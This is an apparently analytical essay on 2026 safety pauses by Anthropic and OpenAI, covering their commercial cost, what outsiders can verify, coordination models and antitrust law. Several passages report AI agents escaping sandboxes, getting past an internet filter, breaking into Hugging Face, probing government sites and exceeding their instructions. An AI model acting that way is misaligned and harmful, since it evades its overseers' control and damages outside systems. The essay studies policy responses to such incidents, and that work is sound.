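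Amodei puts the delay at four months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his account that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Any company needs a few weeks to test a finished model and prepare to sell it, so some of that time wasn't a sacrifice. If Mythos could have gone on sale the day Anthropic announced it, the delay was nine weeks.

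The size of the lead depended on the task. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reprinted Anthropic's published scores. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on realistic programming problems, Mythos scored 77.8% against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it beat Google's best model by only 0.2 points. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* described a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam that put Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ryan Greenblatt doubted the calculation was meaningful.

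Rivals kept releasing models while Anthropic held Mythos back. Meta released Muse Spark the day after the announcement, though it ranked only fourth on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's next large model was already close, and its GPT-5.5 Pro came out before Anthropic's release in June. Epoch AI later scored GPT-5.5 Pro within a point of Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic sold to the public. So whatever lead Anthropic had in April had nearly gone by June, which fits Amodei's statement that the delay probably lost the company a good part of it.

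Amodei said the time let many companies strengthen their systems before models with such skills became common. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The partners therefore had about six months to make repairs before anyone could download something comparable. However, according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

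Anthropic may also have had too few chips to sell Mythos widely. Three days before the announcement, it stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software such as OpenClaw, and the head of Claude Code said the company had to manage its capacity. R&D World noted that Anthropic's chatbot had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, or about 27 hours of outages. Amodei could have had both security and capacity in mind, but if Anthropic couldn't have served many buyers, it gave up fewer sales by turning them away.

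Anthropic was still holding back in June. It sold Fable 5 with strict safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, only to a small number of partners, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). When a biology question set off Fable 5's filter, a weaker model answered instead. This frustrated ordinary biologists, and Amodei said rivals sometimes used it to win customers. In August, Anthropic reduced these substitutions by about 85% in its own tests. The US government also suspended Fable 5 soon after its launch, but that wasn't Anthropic's choice.

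### Why Anthropic's sales don't reveal the cost

Anthropic's sales grew faster while it was holding Mythos back than they did afterwards. According to company statements collected in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion in February, above $30 billion by 6 April and above $47 billion in May. Revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter, and the company expected $10.9 billion in the second, according to Martin Cid Magazine. Its first-half revenue of $16.29 billion implies that it made about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, roughly 140% more than in the first. Revenue grew by less than 50% in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was on sale for most of the period.

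Nobody knows what Anthropic would have sold if it had released Mythos in April, so the figures don't show that holding the model back was free, as a supporter of pauses might conclude, or that the cost came in the third quarter, as an opponent might say.

The spring growth came from products already on sale, mostly to businesses that used Claude for programming. Mythos would have had to share scarce chips with them. Anthropic beat its second-quarter forecast by about 5%, but that doesn't show the delay was harmless, because the company already knew when it made the forecast that Mythos would be off the market for most of the quarter. The announcement may even have helped sales of the older models, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also implies that its maker is ahead. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful".

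In the third quarter, thezvi reported, customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus. Anthropic also faced OpenAI's price cuts, worries about Fable 5's data retention and perhaps a summer lull. These problems had little to do with holding Mythos back, but part of the slowdown could still be a late result of the delay. A model that would have been far ahead of its rivals in April was only level with them in June, so customers had less reason to pay its high price or move their work to it.

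Anthropic's revenue averaged about $0.9 billion a week in the second quarter, so it took in about $8 billion during the nine weeks between the announcement and the release. If selling Mythos would have raised that by 10%, the delay cost roughly $0.8 billion. The true figure could be close to zero if Anthropic had no spare chips, or several times larger if customers choosing their first supplier that spring went to OpenAI and stayed.

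### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models ahead of their release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause was a reaction to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company tests models, and OpenAI also moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI was also slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level of risk for cyberattacks.

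Anthropic didn't announce during the two weeks that it was speeding up, but at first it saw no reason to stop either. On the Friday before, it had said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. By the end of August it had paused some of its work after its models got into outside computer systems during security tests. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Four such sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic suspended some security testing of unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks. Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more careful, while trying not to slow down so much that customers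 left.

The August pause did no obvious damage to OpenAI's sales. GPT-6 Astra went on sale to its first customers on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, and customers on Vercel's gateway were soon spending about twice as much on it as on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's lead can't have shrunk much in two weeks when its closest rival was also partly stopped. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that the pause helped OpenAI keep its staff, because more researchers would have left without it. Several senior people, including the head of safety systems, had just left, but they resigned before the pause, so their departures aren't evidence of whether it persuaded anyone to stay.

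A second, much broader halt followed in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the halt to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to a problem that had already occurred, as it had been in the first halt.

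OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its added safeguards, and gave no date. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks later, and must have tested that model with tools before selling it, so at least part of the halt ended before then. During the halt, engineers couldn't run the most capable models with tools, which ruled out a lot of safety research as well as capability research. A halt that broad is safer in the short run, but it wastes much of the time that the lead-then-slow plan is supposed to provide.

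### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI chose to hold the model back because of a problem it found in its own tests, not because of an accident, though releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would also have carried commercial risks.

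OpenAI lost at most about seven weeks of sales of GPT-6.1, from 1 October until GPT-6.2 replaced it. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout, so it lost only the extra money customers would have spent on a somewhat better model. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A month later, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best product and would keep its lead at least until GPT-6.2 arrived.

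On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending halved between August and October while OpenAI's rose, although a leader in Anthropic's position should have gained customers from a rival that was holding back. Other things affected those shares too, but if they can move this far in the opposite direction from a pause's expected effect, a modest loss from a pause of a few weeks would be impossible to find in the same data.

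### Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 to January 2027

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that smaller research projects were continuing. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and was not prompted by any incident or credible concern about one. But in September, he had given the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of two reasons for slowing the industry down.

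In the same announcement, Anthropic also said it had postponed the general release of some newer models because they didn't meet its standards, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued. It didn't name the models or say how long they had been ready. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quoted Amodei describing the effect of such measures as "costly delays," but he gave no amount.

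Anthropic is using the time mainly for security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work, mostly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur also described restricted computing clusters meant to make the most sensitive models harder to steal. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. He didn't say how serious they were, and he thought companies across the industry were finding flaws on a similar scale.

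A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but a larger share of those who can train models. Much of their work protects the lead, because a rival that steals a model catches up immediately. The alignment work is closer to the purpose of the lead-then-slow plan. Anthropic says it is improving the data and tasks it trains on and, before adopting new training methods, checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

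Six weeks is a third to a half of a three- or four-month lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reported. If that is right, six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 would equal about 12 weeks of progress in 2025. Anthropic won't lose all of that progress, since it can keep improving the models built on its existing base.

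The delay has not cost Anthropic any sales yet. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, so customers have had no reason to react. These releases are consistent with Amodei's September proposal, in which he wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. Any loss should come later in 2027, when the model that Anthropic would have trained in November would have gone on sale.

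### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. For two weeks after training a model that advances its capabilities, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for alignment, security and other safety work, Tech Trenches reported.

Making capability researchers wait 14 days to use each new model slows their work only slightly now, but would slow it more as AI does more of the research. Anthropic released five leading models between 9 June and 9 November (Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), or about one every 38 days. At that rate, its capability researchers would be using the previous model 37% of the time. The wait would reduce their output by about 3% if each new model made them 10% more productive than the last, and by about 18% if each doubled their productivity.

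Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Under that rule, Anthropic's capability researchers could never use its newest model if new models kept arriving at the recent pace. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much smaller commitment, and the company can end the experiment at any time.

### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pretraining delay had happened. Outsiders didn't see the original November date and won't see the training start. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The blog made a similar complaint about the 14-day wait, because Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capability research, and its announcement didn't mention anyone who would check which jobs used the new model.

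The same critic accepts a partial answer to this. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where it said it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its models from theft. Under US law, investors can sue a company over an important false statement in a filing like this without showing that it meant to deceive them. Suing over Amodei's essay would be harder, because they would have to show that he misled them knowingly or recklessly.

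In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. thezvi thought the filing as a whole played down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In the essay, Amodei presented the same kind of delay as evidence of that willingness. If Anthropic had made up a delay to impress the public, it would have had little reason to report it first as a risk to people about to buy its shares. Because the filing was already public, buyers in November knew about a delay before the essay came out, which is another reason to read little into the share price on 30 November.

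The legal risk of making a false statement gives outsiders some assurance that Anthropic delayed, but much less about why. Large training runs often start late because chips arrive late or a new method isn't ready. If Anthropic would have missed its November date anyway, the safety work delayed the run by less than six weeks, but the company could still truthfully say that it had used the time for safety. An outsider would need the company's internal schedule from before the decision to know whether the safety work caused the full delay.

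Outside evaluators could check such a schedule. Amodei described giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees as the key step in verifying promises to slow down. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, long enough to see some of the planning for the next model. But Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Checking a start date would need much less access than METR had, because an evaluator could confirm it from records of when the chips started work on the run, without publishing anything a rival could use.

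Withheld products are easier to check than delayed training, because customers can see what is on sale. The partners could confirm that they had Mythos in April, and anyone could see that the public didn't get a version until June. Only the February date depends on Anthropic's word. OpenAI's August pause is harder to check. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and METR investigated it, so outsiders can be confident about what alarmed OpenAI, but they have only the company's word that it stopped training for two weeks.

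Claims about cost are even harder to check. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's conduct in October, and Amodei answered with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. 凤凰网 pointed out that he gave no figure for the revenue lost by holding Mythos back, or for the harm avoided. thezvi thought that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances that aren't obvious from outside. The chip shortage in April could be one such circumstance.

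Anthropic could provide much better evidence of what it gave up by holding Mythos back. It books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have had a sales forecast before that decision and another one afterwards. The difference between them would be the company's own estimate of the cost, made before anyone knew how the year would turn out. It could have an auditor confirm the difference without publishing either forecast.

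### The cases compared

| Case | What the company held back | How long | Choice or reaction | Effect on sales | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude, 2022 | A finished chatbot | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | Choice | Nothing on sale to lose, but ChatGPT came first | The release date |
| Anthropic, Mythos, 2026 | A finished model, except for partners | 9 weeks from announcement, or 4 months by Amodei's count | Choice, perhaps made easier by a shortage of chips | Unknown; revenue more than doubled in the quarter | The announcement, the partners' access and the release, but not the February date |
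| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | Reaction | No visible loss | The Hugging Face break-in, but not the pause |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Some security tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Reaction | No visible loss | The account in the stock-market filing |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | No end date given; partly over within 8 weeks | Reaction | No visible loss | Very little |
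| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A finished model | Never released; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November | Choice, after poor test results | At most 7 weeks of extra sales | That the model isn't on sale |
| Anthropic, next base model | The start of pretraining | At least 6 weeks, to January 2027 | Choice | None yet | The filing, which carries legal risk |
| Anthropic, some newer models, autumn 2026 | General release, and staff use of one model | Not stated | Choice | Amodei says costly, without a figure | Nothing, since the models have no public names |
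| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Use of a new model to build the next | 2 weeks per model | Choice | None yet | Nothing, unless evaluators see the records |

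## Which pressures remain if every rival slows too

The delays of 2026 mostly lasted a few weeks, and each company decided for itself how long to wait. Many people who work at these companies think none of them could slow down for much longer unless its rivals did too.

### The argument for slowing together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers weren't asking for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. Willison (2026) gave a later count of 1,324 names, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub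 Pachocki.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made a similar request on 4 June, when it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated than if neither did.

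Suppose two companies will each earn $10 billion from their next models if they stay level. If one races while the other slows, it takes $4 billion of the other's sales. Each company that races also causes $3 billion of expected damage to itself and $3 billion to its rival, through lawsuits, lost trust and the risk of a disaster. The table shows what one company ends up with.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
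|---|---|---|
| Company slows | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| Company races | $11 billion | $4 billion |

Racing leaves the company $1 billion better off whatever its rival does, so both race and get $4 billion each instead of $10 billion. A $2 billion fine for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both. The dilemma exists only because a racing company gains more in sales than it loses in damage to itself. If that damage were $5 billion, each company would slow down without any agreement.

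### The proposed rules

In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, listed three things the companies might agree to limit: the computing used for training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

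By November Amodei was asking for a law, because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. Under his proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a frontier company that had trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if safety hadn't improved to match, but Amodei didn't propose any thresholds.

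This measure is milder than a pause, which Amodei still calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies could keep selling their models and training new ones during the wait, but their capability researchers would have to work with older tools.

OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework on 2 June. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the plan would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". After Amodei's September essay, Altman welcomed national safety requirements but said that companies didn't need to wait for a law to start the work.

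A binding rule would help only if someone could enforce it. thezvi supported requiring risk assessments but thought any of the big companies could write a report that satisfied the law without revealing much. He noted that Anthropic had already written a safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own policy alongside it.

### Why others oppose a shared slowdown

Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. His government has supported lighter measures. Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, recommended steps similar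 to embedded evaluators.

Zuckerberg doubted that a general slowdown was necessary. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. In the example, his argument implies that a racing company does itself more than $4 billion of damage. He may be right about dangers that customers can see. But OpenAI's next flagship sold well within weeks of detailed reports of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

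Other critics suspect the leaders want rules to protect their position. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly that wanted a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules. Amodei's proposed law would exempt small companies, which answers part of this complaint. But it would apply to a challenger as soon as it caught up, when it might still have less money for compliance than the leaders.

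The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a version of this objection by comparing the evaluators to published railway rates. Railway cartels lobbied for publication so that no member could secretly undercut the others. Evaluators inside every AI company could likewise assure each company that its rivals were keeping to the slowdown. An honest slowdown would need the same checking, so the comparison doesn't show that the safety argument is a pretext. But it does mean that outsiders can't tell an honest slowdown from a cartel by how it is organized. They would have to look at prices and at whether the companies used the time for safety work.

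The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), distrusted the regulator more than the companies. He pointed out that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

### Sorting the four pressures

Customers leave a pausing company because a rival has something better. If every frontier company stopped releasing models, customers would have no newer model to switch to. They could still switch to a cheaper existing model, but the leader would stay ahead until the slowdown ended. That would suit the leader much better than it would suit a company in third place.

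Researchers would also have fewer places to go if every rival slowed. A pretraining specialist with nothing to train couldn't move to a faster frontier company, though she could join a start-up too small for the rules to cover. Her shares in her current company would still give her a reason to press executives to end the slowdown.

A company owes its computing suppliers the same amount whether or not its rivals are training. A shared slowdown could make these contracts harder to pay for, because the company could charge less rent for its spare chips. A new law forbidding training might not release Anthropic from its largest contracts, since the company can leave them mainly when a supplier breaches or defaults.

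Share prices depend on how much investors expect the company itself to grow. If all AI companies slowed, investors couldn't move their money to a faster one, but they could move it out of AI. Axios reported that about 40% of the stock market's value was tied to expectations about AI. If those shares fell by 20%, the whole market would fall by about 8%, and the government that had imposed the slowdown would face millions of unhappy shareholders. A shared slowdown would therefore move part of this pressure from executives to politicians.

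| Pressure | One company pauses | Every frontier company pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Can buy a rival's newer model | Have no newer frontier model to buy, but can choose cheaper ones |
| Researchers | Can join a faster company | Can join only companies outside the rules, or leave the field |
| Computing contracts | Cost the same while sales suffer | Cost the same while sales grow more slowly, and spare chips are hard to rent out |
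| Share price | Falls if investors expect less growth | Falls for the same reason, across the industry |

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much a shared slowdown would help. This estimate assumes that half of the company's 14% monthly growth in the third quarter came from new models, and that pausing alone would also cost it 5% of its revenue each month, the middle estimate of customer losses. Over six months, Anthropic would take in $55.0 billion without a pause, $43.2 billion if everyone paused, and $35.9 billion if it paused alone. Pausing alone would therefore cost it about $19 billion in sales, and a shared pause would avoid about $7 billion of that loss.

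If only a quarter of the company's growth came from new models, a shared pause would remove more than half the cost of pausing alone. A large cost would still remain, because customers buy more when models improve, even if they never consider changing supplier. Nobody outside the company knows what fraction of its growth comes from new models.

### Open models outside the rules

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can keep its safety only as high as D/e, where D is its lead and e is enmity. The paper doesn't consider a legal minimum level of safety, m, for every team, but one is easy to add. To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − D, and the law forbids it to go below m. The leader can therefore raise its safety to m + D without being overtaken.

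With a lead of 0.2 and a legal minimum of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level at 0.7 without falling behind. The chance of disaster falls to 30%, compared with 60% without the law if enmity is 0.5. Enmity no longer matters, because the rival can't act on it.

If a developer that the law doesn't cover is 0.3 behind the leader and enmity is 0.5, the leader's limit is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. With enmity of 1, the limit would be 0.3, which is below the legal minimum. The outsider could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be about 80%, the same as without the law. The law works well when outsiders are far behind or care little about losing, but it can fail completely when they are close behind and desperate to win.

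Amodei's law would bind American companies, but the best open models come mostly from China and are a few months behind the frontier. Freedom Bunker reported that Chinese open models cost up to 30 times less than American ones. Customers pay more for closed models because they are better, and a long slowdown would shrink that advantage. Customers would have little new reason to leave in the first few months, but after about half a year, open models could match the frontier at a fraction of the price, and the pressure from customers would return.

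Freedom Bunker also argued that a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a large share of any company's lead over its American rivals, but this is true only if the company waits alone. If they all wait, their relative positions don't change, but they lose some of their lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months. They would lose less than the full 60 to 90 days on each model, since training and research would continue with older tools. The slowdown could also delay developers who learn by copying American models.

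China could join the slowdown, but the proposal gives it little reason to. Amodei wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the September proposal a "Cold War playbook". thezvi thought that the US had enough of an advantage, and enough other ways of restraining China, to take reasonable precautions anyway.

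### Companies with other income

The two pressures that remain in a shared slowdown weigh less on Google and Meta, which have advertising income. Six months of slow growth would inconvenience Google, while OpenAI would have to explain it to investors as it tried to raise money. A rule that treats every company the same would therefore favor those with other businesses, and the companies that depend on AI would be the first to ask to end it.

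The public positions on a slowdown don't follow the pattern one might expect from the companies' incomes, with Google and Meta in favour and the others opposed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed Amodei in September, as did Google DeepMind's Hassabis, while Zuckerberg objected. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Meta's place behind the leaders may explain Zuckerberg's view better than its income does, because a slowdown would make it harder for Meta to catch up. But SpaceXAI isn't a leader either, and Musk supported the idea.

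### A slowdown that saves money

Training is so expensive that a shared slowdown might help the companies financially. The American Conservative suggested that this was the point of the proposal, since the companies could cut their investment without fear that a rival would overtake them.

A pause would disappoint shareholders who had invested for growth, even if it left the company very profitable. If Anthropic could have saved the roughly $2.2 billion a month it spent on computing for training and research in the third quarter, its monthly costs, excluding the donation charge, would have fallen from about $5.2 billion to $3.0 billion. With the same revenue, it would have made about $32 billion a year before tax. At 25 times that profit, the company would be worth about $800 billion, a little over half its valuation when investors bought shares in November.

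Anthropic also couldn't save the $2.2 billion quickly, because most of the chips are under contracts it can't cancel. It could use the chips to serve more customers, or stop signing new contracts. New contracts take 12 to 18 months to deliver capacity, so a slowdown would relieve the pressure from suppliers if it lasted several years, but not if it lasted only several months.

A company that stopped training and kept the savings would also miss the purpose of the slowdown. Amodei's proposal to tie further capability gains to safety gains partly addresses this, since a company that did no safety work could not make its models more capable.

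### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

Holland & Knight warned that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, in which case even a compelling safety argument probably wouldn't make it legal. Companies that promise to slow down together face much more legal risk than companies that jointly fund safety research and set their own timetables. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued instead that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects it.

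An agreement to slow down can also cause legal trouble without being in writing. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow down. They claim the deal would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. As evidence, they cited the other companies' leaders endorsing Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They also cited the July employees' statement, whose signers had asked for the government's help because the companies couldn't slow down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or exemptions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

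Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. By early October, though, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

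Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes the same distinction as Lehane. Companies can probably share information about attacks, flaws and incidents. US regulators took the same view of sharing information about cybersecurity threats in 2014. Agreeing on release dates or the pace of research is much riskier. The Justice Department could issue guidance or review a particular plan in advance, but that wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

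If Congress required a 60-day wait, AI companies could get into legal trouble by agreeing that none of them would wait longer. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for much the same thing, because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Each AI company would therefore have to decide alone whether to wait a ninetieth day, and while it waited, its customers and researchers could again leave for a rival that hadn't.
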